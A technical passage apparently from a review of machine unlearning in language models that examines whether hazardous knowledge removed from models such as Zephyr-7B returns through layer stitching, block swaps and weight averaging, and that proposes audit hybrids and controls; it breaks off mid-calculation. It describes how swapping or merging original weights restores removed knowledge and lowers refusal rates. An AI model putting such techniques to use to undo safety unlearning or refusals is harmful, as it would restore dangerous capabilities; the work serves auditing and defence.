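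In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name the color of a plain patch and another to recognize grayscale handwritten digits. When a connector joined the early layers of the color network to the late layers of the digit network, the combined network classified plain color patches with 100% accuracy, although none of the pictures contained a digit. The connector had learned which color should trigger which of the ten outputs. Smith and colleagues then replaced the donor network with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and that also worked. The paper extends an argument from a workshop paper by Smith and Marcu (2024), *Comparing Apples and Oranges*.

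A connector trained on WMDP questions could similarly learn to turn patterns in the donor's activations into answer letters. Insulla and colleagues suggest measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a network with random weights. Any above-chance accuracy in such a hybrid must come from the connector or the receiver.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. It trains the connector $T$ without labels, only to reproduce the activations that the receiver itself would have at that point:

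$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert T(h_d(x)) - h_r(x)\big\rVert$$

where $h_d$ and $h_r$ are the activations of donor and receiver. With this method, every layer in their sanity check was most similar to itself. For unlearning, one could fit $T$ on harmless text alone and freeze it before the hybrid sees any question from the forget set, so that it has no chance to learn the answers.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call direct matching too strict, because it penalizes differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. They instead train the connector on artificial images that look different from the real ones but produce nearly the same activations in the donor. If the donor ignores shape, these images may have the wrong shapes, and a receiver that relies on shape will respond to them differently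 than to the real images, which shows that the two networks use different information.

The Zephyr hybrids have no connector, so nothing in them could have learned the task during assembly. The color experiment is still relevant to them because the digit network's late layers produced the right output for every patch with no color information of their own. An unlearned model's upper blocks may likewise only be turning the donor's signal into a letter.

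### The same splice into a model that never learned the facts

To settle the question, researchers can insert the same layers from the original model, in the same positions, into a compatible model that never learned the hazardous material. Any correct answers this second model gives, beyond what it could already guess, must come from the inserted layers. If the unlearned model does better with the same layers inserted, the difference suggests that it kept some of the knowledge.

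This takes three models with a shared history, and invented facts are the easiest material. Starting from one base model:

1. Train a copy on the invented facts together with other text. This is the original.
2. Train another copy on the other text alone. This is the never-trained receiver.
3. Unlearn the invented facts from the original. This is the unlearned model.

The next step is to put the same original blocks into both receivers and test both hybrids on the invented facts and on harmless questions. The harmless questions show whether the splice works at all. Suppose both receivers score 30% on their own and the hybrid with the unlearned model scores 63%. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes for the other hybrid.

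| Hybrid with the never-trained receiver | Advantage of the unlearned receiver | Likely source of the recovered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1 point | the original blocks |
| 46% | 17 points | both |
| 31% | 32 points | the unlearned model |

When recall takes several steps, an answer may need contributions from both the original blocks and the unlearned model, so the middle row doesn't mean that the original blocks supplied exactly half of the facts. The comparison should also cover several stitching depths. Near the output, both hybrids will match the original because they contain few of the receiver's layers. An advantage at shallow layers would be the clearest sign of retained knowledge, because the few donor layers used there are unlikely to have computed the answer.

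Some published work comes close to this control. For *TULIP*, Kim and colleagues trained an oracle that was not trained on the forgotten authors, and a single vector from the fully trained copy was enough to make it answer correctly. At the depths where that works, an unlearned model would pass the same test whether or not it had kept the facts. Lee and colleagues also use a model that was never trained on the forgotten material, but as a donor, so their score measures what the unlearned model's activations contain rather than what its later blocks can do with the original model's activations.

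Sharma and Trivedi did not have such a receiver for Zephyr. Making one would be expensive, because it would require returning to an early pretraining checkpoint and repeating the rest of pretraining without the hazardous biology. The checkpoint would have to be early enough that the model had learned little of that material, but late enough that the retrained model's blocks would still be compatible with the original's.

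Until someone does this, the evidence that the Zephyr models retain the knowledge comes from RMU's and ELM's unchanged blocks and from the fixed directions, which recovered between 37% and 74% of the lost accuracy. Full stitches and block swaps recover more, up to about 100%. The extra recovery may come from knowledge that only the original blocks contain, or from knowledge that the unlearned model still has but that a single fixed direction is too crude to bring back.

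## When averaging or merging weights undoes unlearning

Developers average model weights for reasons unrelated to unlearning. *ORBIT* (2026) describes averaging a fine-tuned model with its pretrained starting point as a simple way to reduce forgetting caused by fine-tuning, and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) lists repairing such forgetting among the main uses of merging. Unlearning is deliberate forgetting, so merging an unlearned model with the original may undo it. Such a merge gives no new knowledge to someone who can download the original, but a developer could restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

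Averaging an unlearned model's weights with those of models that never went through unlearning shrinks the change that unlearning made, so it should be more likely to restore the hazardous knowledge than merging methods that add the whole change. The few existing tests suggest that unlearning methods vary a lot in how much the change can shrink before the knowledge returns.

### The unlearned model as the original plus an edit

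Write the unlearned weights as the original weights plus an edit $\delta$:

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + \delta$$

The straight line between the two models becomes $\theta(t)=\theta_o+t\delta$, so $t$ is the share of the edit that remains.

A relative is another model fine-tuned from the same original, for example to write better French. Its weights are $\theta_i=\theta_o+\tau_i$, and $\tau_i$ is called its task vector. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds task vectors to the original with a scale $\lambda$:

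$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_o + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$$

Adding the task vectors for French and programming to a model tends to give it both skills, and subtracting one tends to remove that skill. The edit $\delta$ is also a task vector, so a developer can add it to a related model.

Some unlearning methods use task vectors. The simplest fine-tunes the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) instead starts from a model fine-tuned on both the forget and retain sets, estimates which part of the weight change came from the forget set, and subtracts that part. The paper tests this mostly on image classifiers, with a preliminary experiment on Llama-3.2-3B.

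### How averaging dilutes the edit

Suppose a developer has a model that has unlearned Australian geography and three relatives fine-tuned from the original for French, cooking and programming. In general, with one unlearned model and $n-1$ relatives, the average is

$$\frac1n\Big[(\theta_o+\delta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\theta_o+\tau_i)\Big] = \theta_o+\frac{\delta}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\tau_i$$

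Averaging four models leaves a quarter of the edit. It keeps the original weights in full, and they still encode that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

If the developer instead fine-tunes the related models from the unlearned model, each has weights $\theta_o+\delta+\tau_i$, and their average contains all of $\delta$, provided that none of the fine-tuning runs reversed it. Whether unlearning comes before or after fine-tuning therefore matters more than how many models are averaged.

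| Merge of four models | Share of the edit left |
|---|---|
| Average of one unlearned model and three relatives of the original | 25% |
| Average of two models descended from the unlearned one and two from the original | 50% |
| Average of four models descended from the unlearned one | 100% |
| Task arithmetic with one edit and three task vectors, $\lambda=1$ | 100% |
| The same with $\lambda=0.4$ | 40% |
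| Task arithmetic with two descendants of the unlearned model, measured from the original, $\lambda=1$ | 200% |

The last row shows a different risk. If two related models both contain the unlearning edit and the developer measures their changes from the original model, task arithmetic adds the edit twice. The hazardous knowledge should stay hidden, but doubling the edit may damage other abilities.

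Averaging the weights of four models fine-tuned from the same base shrinks each model's changes to a quarter of their size. This weakens the unlearning edit, along with skills the other models learned, such as French or programming. Averaging works best for models fine-tuned on the same task, because their changes largely agree and so survive. When none of the other models went through unlearning, they have no matching changes to preserve the unlearning edit.

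Some merging methods don't dilute all changes equally. TIES-merging first sets the smallest weight changes to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the models' changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the nonzero changes in that direction. Suppose unlearning raised a weight by 0.6, and the model is merged with three related models, of which one raised the weight by 0.2, one lowered it by 0.1 and one left it unchanged. A plain average raises the weight by 0.175, but TIES raises it by 0.4. If none of the related models had changed the weight, TIES would keep the full 0.6. But TIES can also discard a small unlearning change entirely, when the related models' combined change to that weight is larger and in the opposite direction.

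A merge can also cancel an edit outright. If unlearning subtracted $\lambda\tau$, where $\tau$ is the change from training on the forget set, then averaging the result with a model that contains $+\lambda\tau$ gives

$$\tfrac12(\theta_o-\lambda\tau)+\tfrac12(\theta_o+\lambda\tau)=\theta_o$$

This is exactly the original model. A related model trained on Australian travel guides could partly cancel an edit about Australian geography in this way, even under task arithmetic.

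There is some reason to expect that even mildly diluting RMU's edit with the original weights would restore the knowledge. The edited matrices write directly to the residual stream, so scaling the edit by $t$ scales the noise that block 6 adds by exactly $t$. The scaling need not be exact for blocks 7 and 8, because their inputs also change. In the earlier threshold calculation, the three blocks at half strength leave a signal of 0.55, well above the cutoff of 0.25. The version with noise also predicts recovery, since half strength adds only 1.5 units and the later blocks tolerate two. Both calculations would fail if the noise were many times larger than the later blocks can tolerate.

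None of the studies discussed here averaged an unlearned language model with models fine-tuned from the original for other tasks, or tested image generators with erased concepts. The same algebra applies to image generators, but the dilution result is a prediction in both cases.

### How much of the edit forgetting requires

The closest evidence for language models comes from merging an unlearned model with the original. Cheng and Amiri evaluated models at 16 evenly spaced points on each path they studied, a fifteenth of the path apart. For language models, they used TOFU, WMDP's cybersecurity questions and MUSE, a benchmark built on news and books, with five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. They also tested classifiers for images, drug interactions described in text, and statements about pairs of images.

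As the weights were interpolated from the original model to the unlearned one, the models behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only past some threshold. Performance on the retain set changed far less. If the threshold lies beyond the midpoint, an equal average with the original restores most of the knowledge. Cheng and Amiri describe the threshold only qualitatively, so we can't tell from their account how much of the edit must be kept to preserve forgetting with any particular method.

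Verbatim recall fell before factual knowledge did. MUSE measures verbatim recall by how closely the model reproduces passages from the forget set, and factual knowledge by its answers to questions about them. Partway along the line, a model might no longer recite a paragraph about Canberra but still answer that it is Australia's capital. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". Testing a merged model only for copied text would therefore miss knowledge that had come back.

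Training did not follow this line, so the order of changes along it may differ from the order in which they happened during unlearning. The threshold on TOFU may also come partly from its measure, forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model. This p-value can stay near zero while the outputs gradually become more similar, and then rise quickly. The MUSE scores measure text overlap and don't have this problem.

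### Paths between two unlearned models

Most of Cheng and Amiri's paper concerns a different path, which joins two unlearned models made from the same original. If their edits are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the straight line between them is

$$\theta(t)=\theta_o+(1-t)\,\delta_1+t\,\delta_2$$

The two edits' shares always add up to 1, so one edit replaces the other as $t$ grows. The original model lies on the line between the two edited models only in special cases, such as when the edits point in opposite directions. A smooth path shows that the two removals are compatible, but it does not show what happens when either model is mixed with a related model that still has the knowledge.

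Cheng and Amiri call two unlearned models connected if, along a path between their weights, the retain loss never rises above, and the forget loss never falls below, a straight line between the losses at the two ends. The path can also be curved, with a middle point found by training. They measure failures by the barrier, which is how far forget-set scores rise above the worse of the two endpoints. Pairs that differed only in their random seed had an average barrier of 1.2 and a maximum of 3.0. The maximum rose to 8.8 when only one model had learned its examples in order of difficulty, and to 8.1 when only one had used an optimizer that takes curvature into account. Averaging two models unlearned by the same method can therefore restore some knowledge if their training procedures differed.

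For gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, some smooth paths connected two models that had both unlearned badly. Barriers were smaller for larger models and larger forget sets, but the unlearning was also worse. In one RMU experiment, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed along the path, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between +100 and −100.

Averaging several models unlearned with RMU should weaken the noise less than averaging one of them with models that still have the knowledge. If two runs draw independent random directions, their noise vectors will be almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the average of the two will have about 71% of the length of each. With $n$ such models the length falls to roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so four of them keep half of the noise, compared with a quarter when only one of the four was unlearned.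 This assumes that averaging the weights roughly averages the noise.

Cheng and Amiri also used paths between unlearned models to make a stronger one. They averaged two NPO models with three points on the path between them, and accuracy on WMDP fell from 24.1% to 21.5%. Both scores are below chance, so the drop is weak evidence of deeper forgetting. The averaged model also regained less of its cybersecurity knowledge than a standard NPO model after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is a more useful result.

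Finally, Cheng and Amiri interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned models and those of a model retrained without the forget set. Most methods showed clear barriers in the forgetting scores, even where the models at both ends were about equally useful. Only NPO connected smoothly. Cheng and Amiri infer that NPO resembles retraining in its internal mechanism, while the other methods reach a similar result differently. This inference relies on work by Lubana and colleagues (2023), who connect straight low-loss paths with shared mechanisms. Researchers disagree about how close that connection is. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), cites one study that found functionally different models within a connected region and another that found no simple correlation between connectivity and functional similarity. NPO's smooth path is therefore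 only weak evidence that it removes knowledge as retraining would.

### What averaging does to the features

A threshold in accuracy can arise even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly. The reason comes from a property called cross-task linearity. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, extended the earlier finding about features in connected networks to models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks. At each layer $\ell$,

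$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j\big)\approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

This version needs no scaling factor, and the two models don't have to do equally well on the same data, so it can apply to a forget set.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the property in small image networks, vision transformers and the language model T5. They also extended it to averages of many models, assuming that if models A and B have the property and B and C have it, then A and C do too. If the property holds at the output layer, the logits of an averaged model are about the average of the individual models' logits.

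Take a question with two options, Canberra and Sydney. Let $m$ be the lead in logits that the original gives Canberra, and let $s$ be the lead that the unlearned model gives Sydney. On the line between them, Canberra's lead is

$$(1-t)\,m - t\,s$$

and the answer flips at $t=m/(m+s)$. The table takes $m=4$.

| Unlearned model's lead for Sydney | Share of the edit at which the answer flips |
|---|---|
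| 0 (undecided) | 100% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 20% |

If unlearning only made the model undecided, averaging in any share of the original restores the right answer. If unlearning made the model strongly prefer a wrong answer, restoring the right one takes a much larger share. Suppose we average one unlearned model, which prefers a wrong answer by a lead of $s$, with $n-1$ related models that each prefer Canberra, the right answer, by a lead of $m$. The average still favors Canberra as long as $s<(n-1)m$. With four models, the unlearned model's lead would have to be more than three times each related model's lead for the wrong answer to prevail.

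This also suggests why verbatim recall is the first to drop on MUSE. A long quotation is wrong as soon as one token changes, and its weakest token may change early, whereas a short answer depends on only a few tokens.

In another experiment, which connected merging to stitching, Zhou and colleagues averaged the features of two fine-tuned vision transformers at block 9 and passed them to the later blocks of the pretrained model. This hybrid could do both models' tasks, but it could do only one when given the features of either model alone. If the same holds after unlearning, later blocks should be able to use an answer signal that averaging has weakened.

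But Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, and the property may not hold as well for unlearned models. It became stronger when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, whereas unlearning pushes the model away from part of what pretraining taught it. RMU is a particular worry because each block rescales the residual stream, so a very large vector can dominate even after dilution. If the noise were 20 times as large as the useful signal, a tenth of it would still be about twice as large as the signal that remained. Measuring the features of a diluted RMU model on forget-set questions would show which estimate is more accurate.

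### Averaging only some layers

A developer may also average only some layers and take the rest from one model. Adilova and colleagues found that this often works even when averaging every layer fails. They compared pairs of image networks throughout training, averaging one layer at a time in equal shares. Averaging the whole network produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer did not, a pattern they call layer-wise linear mode connectivity.

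A simple illustration is a network with two weights and the loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$. Both $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(2,\,0.5)$ have a loss of zero, but their average, $(1.25,\,1.25)$, has a loss of 0.32. Averaging only the second weight and keeping the first at 0.5 gives $(0.5,\,1.25)$, with a loss of 0.14. Averaging only the first and keeping the second at 2 gives $(1.25,\,2)$, with a loss of 2.25. The effect of averaging a layer therefore depends on which layer it is and on the model around it.

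The result held for language models, with exceptions. In a small 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, most layers could be averaged separately, but some early layers had barriers when the starting weights differed and the learning rate was low. The last layer had a large barrier when it shared its weights with the first. Smaller Pythia models also had barriers in their last layer. When Adilova and colleagues averaged more and more layers of an image network together, the middle layers caused the barrier.

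Layer-wise connectivity implies that an unlearned model will probably still write fluent text after a partial merge. The effect on the removed knowledge depends on whether the averaged layers contain the edit. RMU's edit is in blocks 6 to 8, so averaging any other blocks with those of a related model leaves it intact, while averaging only those three blocks dilutes it as much as averaging the entire model would. Averaging a single block in equal shares moves its weights half as far as swapping the block would.

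A low barrier on the forget set is not evidence that the removal survived. Adilova and colleagues warn that when two models differ greatly in performance, a model between them can perform poorly even without a barrier. In unlearning, the concern is instead that the merged model performs too well on the forget set. If the original model has a loss of 2 on the forget set and the unlearned model has a loss of 10, a merged model with a loss of 5 shows no barrier because its loss is below their average of 6, but it has regained much of the knowledge.

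### Dilution in an image-text model

In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened an unlearning edit to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting label. They trained CLIP to forget a class of pictures, retrained it on similar pictures it should keep, and then averaged its weights with the original model's to recover its general abilities.

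The table gives their results for forgetting airplanes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their formula multiplies the unlearned weights by the mixing number, but the accuracies make sense only if that number is the original model's share of the mix, so that is what it means in the table.

| Original's share | Edit left | Airplanes | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
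| 10% | 90% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
| 65% | 35% | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 70% | 30% | 12.8% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |

The original model scored 69.2% on airplanes and 62.3% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With 30% of the edit left, airplane accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but with a tenth left it had recovered almost completely. Averaging the edited model equally with one or even two unedited models would therefore probably have kept the removal, while averaging it with nine would have lost it.

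This is the clearest direct evidence of both a threshold and dilution, but the threshold's position may not be a good guide to language models because the edit was extremely strong. With 90% of it in place, the model could hardly classify anything in ImageNet, so it could lose much of the edit and still fail on airplanes. In the terms of the earlier table, its lead for wrong answers was large. RMU and ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one or two points, so there is no sign that they overshoot to a similar degree, though they may still overshoot on the forget set.

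Zhang and colleagues also merged models that had forgotten different classes, and the merged model kept every removal:

| Model | Airplanes | Ships | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Unlearned on ships | 78.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Unlearned on airplanes | 0.0% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Merge of these two | 10.0% | 10.0% | 58.4% |
| Merge of these two and one unlearned on cats | 5.7% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

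The first merge combined a model that had unlearned airplanes with one that had unlearned ships but still recognized most airplanes, and the unlearning of airplanes survived. Adding a third model that recognized 72.7% of airplanes lowered the merged model's accuracy on them further, whereas dilution alone should have raised it. The edits may overlap, so that forgetting cats also helps suppress airplanes. Or the merge may have added the edits instead of averaging them, which would have left each at full strength. Zhang and colleagues write that the models can be "simply merged" and give no mixing weights for this experiment, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

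### Merging and forgetting more generally

*Forgetting of Task-specific Knowledge in Model Merging-based Continual Learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) tested more directly whether merging favors what several models share. The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures with a small patch in one corner that indicated the right class. One model learned to use colored patches and another learned to use patches of gray noise. Each scored above 98.5% when its own patch was present. When the researchers mixed the two models' weights in different proportions, the ability to use either patch faded quickly as the share of the model that had learned it fell. When both models had learned the colored patches, the ability survived at every proportion.

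The result by Hess and colleagues suggests that when an unlearned model is merged with several relatives that never went through unlearning, the removal will fade and the hazardous knowledge will return. The ability to use a patch faded because it came from fine-tuning, so it was part of a weight change that the average diluted. The removal is also such a weight change. The hazardous knowledge came from pretraining and is in $\theta_o$, which the average contains in full, so it should not fade in a merge of an original and an unlearned model, even though only the original shows it.

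Merging successive states of one model also preserved knowledge better than merging models trained in parallel. Accuracy on pictures without patches rose as high as 62.69%, above both of the models being merged and the pretrained model's 61.3%. An original model and its unlearned version are also successive states, so their average is more likely to work well. But even between successive states, an ability faded quickly if only one of them had it.

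If all the merged models have unlearned the same material, the removal should survive. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged two unlearned versions of OLMo-7B to balance one that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting and retention, the two models reached 0.968 and 0.659, and their TIES merge reached 0.939. The merge's MMLU accuracy was 48.0%, close to the milder model's 49.1%. On a test that uses a model's losses to guess whether it was trained on a text, the two original models scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merge scored 0.501, where 0.5 means the guesses are no better than chance.

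TIES merging reached an overall score of 0.806, compared with only 0.244 for plain linear merging. Because that score combines several measures, including this test and MMLU, it doesn't show whether linear merging brought back knowledge or failed in some other way. The TIES merge often answered with strings of repeated digits, though, and it scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the original.

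Merging a model back toward its base model also doesn't reliably restore what training has suppressed. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) merged one programming model and two step-by-step reasoning models with the checkpoints they had started from. Even a small share of the earlier checkpoint worsened the performance of the programming model and one of the reasoning models. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

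*MergeBench* (2025) reports the opposite for merges of specialized language models, which kept more of the base model's knowledge than models fine-tuned in the usual way. Smaller scales $\lambda$ led to less forgetting because they kept the merged weights closer to the base. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models may have drifted unusually far from their starting points, which would explain much of the disagreement. If that distance explains the difference, most unlearned models should be easy to merge back. RMU's small edit, for example, probably moves the weights much less than full training in programming or reasoning does.

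## How to predict and test for recovery by recombination

No measurement of how far unlearning moved the weights has yet predicted recovery by recombination. Such a measurement would let a developer predict recovery by comparing the checkpoints from before and after unlearning, without building any hybrids. A developer who has both checkpoints can still test for recovery by building hybrids and scoring them. This takes no training and, for some unlearning methods, only a handful of hybrids.

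### Predicting recovery from weights and activations

Sharma and Trivedi looked for properties that predict how deep they had to stitch in a base model's activations before a fine-tuned model returned to its old behavior. They used 29 combinations of a model pair and a behavior (such as refusing harmful requests or declining offers of power), none of which involved unlearning. The table gives rank correlations, which are 0 when two rankings are unrelated, 1 when they are identical, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

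| Candidate predictor | Correlation with the depth of reversal |
|---|---|
| Layer that follows the largest weight change | 0.35 |
| Layer that divides the total weight change in half | 0.32 |
| Layer where the growth of the activation difference bends | −0.02 |
| Layer where that difference is most alike across prompts | −0.01 |

The activation measures had no predictive value. The weight measures did slightly better, but with 29 cases, correlations this weak could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.09). The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate relation, since the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0 to 0.63. In models that Sharma and Trivedi trained themselves, the amount of data, number of epochs and adapter size moved the reversal by up to eight layers, in no consistent direction.

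Similarity between activations is a poor guide too. Lee and colleagues validated their depth score by testing whether it could distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one trained without it. On that test, a score based on CKA, the similarity measure Laubrock used, was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlearning can rearrange a model's activations a lot without removing the knowledge.

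Researchers have had more success in predicting relearning, which is brief further training that brings removed knowledge back. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose a score called the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forget set. For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, they define two kinds of importance:

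$$F_{ij}=|W_{o,ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{o,ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

Here $W_o$ holds the original weights, $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active input $j$ is on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij}=(W_{u,ij}-W_{o,ij})^2$ for the squared change in each weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

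where the cosine is near 1 if the largest changes fall on the most important weights. Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The input to one has an activation of 4 on text about Australia and 1 on other text, and the input to the other has the reverse. If unlearning changes only the "Australia" weight, FRAG is about 0.94. If it changes both equally, FRAG is 0. Doubling all the changes makes no difference.

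The reasoning behind the score is that training changes a weight in proportion to how active its input is. Further training on ordinary text therefore barely alters weights whose inputs are active only on the forgotten topic, so earlier changes to those weights survive.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 unlearned Llama models, which covered five methods, three sizes of forget set and two model sizes. FRAG's rank correlation with the amount of knowledge relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the overall distance between the weights. Six of the models came from a pruning method that Chen and colleagues had designed on the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for weight distance.

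They also showed that distance can be misleading. Random noise moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B almost as far as their pruning method did, so the two would appear about equally robust if judged by distance. But the noise removed almost no knowledge, and the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. FRAG, multiplied by 100, was 0.4 for the noise and 9.2 for the pruning. FRAG is less useful for ranking methods that spread small changes over many weights, because they all score close to zero.

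FRAG estimates how well the edited weights are shielded from training, which is the only way relearning can change them. A block swap replaces the edited weights directly, whether or not they are shielded. For example, suppose unlearning had changed only one block, and within it only weights important for the forget set. FRAG could be high, but swapping in the original block would restore the original model exactly. None of the studies discussed here has compared FRAG with recovery in hybrid models.

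Chen and colleagues also tried to predict relearning from the loss barrier between the original and unlearned models. The barrier was zero for 42 of the 46 models they tested, so they could not use it to rank the models. A developer therefore has to build hybrids of the two models to test whether recombination restores the knowledge.

### Which hybrids to build

An audit can begin by comparing the two checkpoints block by block, since swapping identical blocks changes nothing. RMU changed three blocks of Zephyr-7B, so apart from the two parent models there are only $2^3-2=6$ ways to combine whole blocks, and an audit can test them all. ELM changed four blocks, which gives 14 combinations. SimNPO changed all 32, which gives more than four billion, so the audit has to sample:

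| Hybrids of two 32-block models | Number |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model with one original block | 32 |
| Unlearned model with 2 neighboring original blocks | 31 |
| Unlearned model with 4 neighboring original blocks | 29 |
| Unlearned model with 8 neighboring original blocks | 25 |
| Original model with 1, 2, 4 or 8 neighboring unlearned blocks | 117 |
| Averages of the two models | 14 |
| Total | 248 |

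The larger windows matter because blocks can act jointly. Llama-2-7B-chat kept refusing harmful requests with any four neighboring base blocks swapped in, and stopped refusing only with some windows of eight. An audit that swapped only single blocks would have missed this. Swapping in both directions distinguishes a removal that a few blocks can produce from one that needs changes throughout the model.

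An audit can average the models' weights at 16 evenly spaced points, including the two parent models, as Cheng and Amiri did. One equal average is not enough, because accuracy may change abruptly near either end, as it did in the CLIP experiment. When Sharma and Trivedi mixed activations instead of weights, the response was similarly uneven. Refusals stayed the same until more than half of the fine-tuned activation had been replaced, and then fell steadily. A useful summary is the share of the edit that remains when half of the lost accuracy has returned. Testing extra points near that share would locate it more precisely.

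Every hybrid should also be tested for general ability. A test of 1,000 MMLU questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to detect damage that the 60 questions in Sharma and Trivedi's layer sweep could have missed.

MMLU alone can still miss failures on harmless questions that contain words from the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, showed that a single such word can make an unlearned model fail. For example, a model that has unlearned Australian geography might fail at simple arithmetic about a shop in Canberra. An audit should include some harmless questions with forget-set words. If a hybrid answers them better than the unlearned model does, part of its gain on the forget set may also come from repairing this side effect.

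### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a high score:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Swap blocks that unlearning left unchanged | Mistakes in assembling or scoring the hybrids |
| Make a random change of equal size in the same block | Any disturbance of that block would have raised the score |
| Test general ability | The swap repaired the model in general |
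| Give the donor the answer options in another order | The receiver answered from its own copy of the question |
| Put the same original blocks into a model that never learned the material | The original blocks supplied the answers by themselves |

Swapping blocks that are identical in both models is a null test, because it should leave the score unchanged. If the score changes under deterministic scoring, the code has an error. If unlearning changed every block, the null test can swap a block for a copy of itself. The matching positive test replaces every part of the unlearned model with the original's, and the result must score exactly as the original does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure with both kinds of check for measuring how methods that make models run faster affect the quality of their output.

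For the random change, plain noise is a poor match for a low-rank edit such as ELM's, because noise spreads over all directions. A closer match rotates the real difference between the two models' weights:

$$W' = W_u + Q\,(W_o-W_u)$$

Here $Q$ is a random rotation matrix, and setting it to the identity matrix gives the real swap. The rotated change has the same total size and rank as the real swap but points in unrelated directions. If it also restores accuracy, the answers must have been in the unlearned model, because random directions cannot contain them. The result would also mean that almost any disturbance can undo the unlearning.

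Sharma and Trivedi ran a similar control on activations. A full stitch lowered the refusal rate from 93% to 56% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 61% in Tülu-3-8B, while random noise of the same size left both rates unchanged.

Reordering the answer options for the donor alone works only with activation stitching, where the donor and receiver can process different copies of a question. A block swap produces a single model that reads one copy. Reordering the options for that model is still useful, because it exposes small gains that come from a new preference for one letter, such as C.

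A receiver that never learned the material is the control that takes the most resources, but results from image classifiers show how informative it can be. *RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025) searched for changes to a picture that were too small to alter what a person would see but would make an unlearned classifier recognize a forgotten class again. On one set of small photographs, these changes raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 98.3% for one unlearning method and from 0% to 7.1% for another. A model retrained without the class stayed at 0% on that set and on two other sets of images. The recovered accuracy therefore reflects something that the unlearned models had kept.

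Jang and colleagues found the opposite with a different probe. Amplifying features from the original model restored birds even in a retrained model. Auditors therefore can't use this baseline from another experiment and have to run the same splice on their own control model.

With invented facts, a developer can also train receivers on a chosen share of the material. Lee and colleagues checked their depth score this way. For the smallest Llama model, the score was 0.153 when the model was trained without 10% of the forget set, 0.496 when it was trained without half, and 1.000 when it was trained on none of it. A recovery test that can't rank such models correctly isn't ready to use on a model whose knowledge is unknown.

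### Calculating the recovery fraction

For the RMU model with its original block 6 restored, the recovery fraction $r$, the share of the lost accuracy that a hybrid regains, is

$$r=\frac{0.63-0.303}{0.650-0.303}=\frac{0.327}{0.347}=0.94$$

and with block 8 restored,

$$r=\frac{0.47-0.303}{0.347}=0.48$$

The accuracies of the hybrid, the unlearned model and the original are all estimates, so the fraction is less certain than any of them. If $n$ questions give an accuracy $A$, its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is $\sigma=\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Treating the three errors as independent, the standard error of the recovery fraction is approximately

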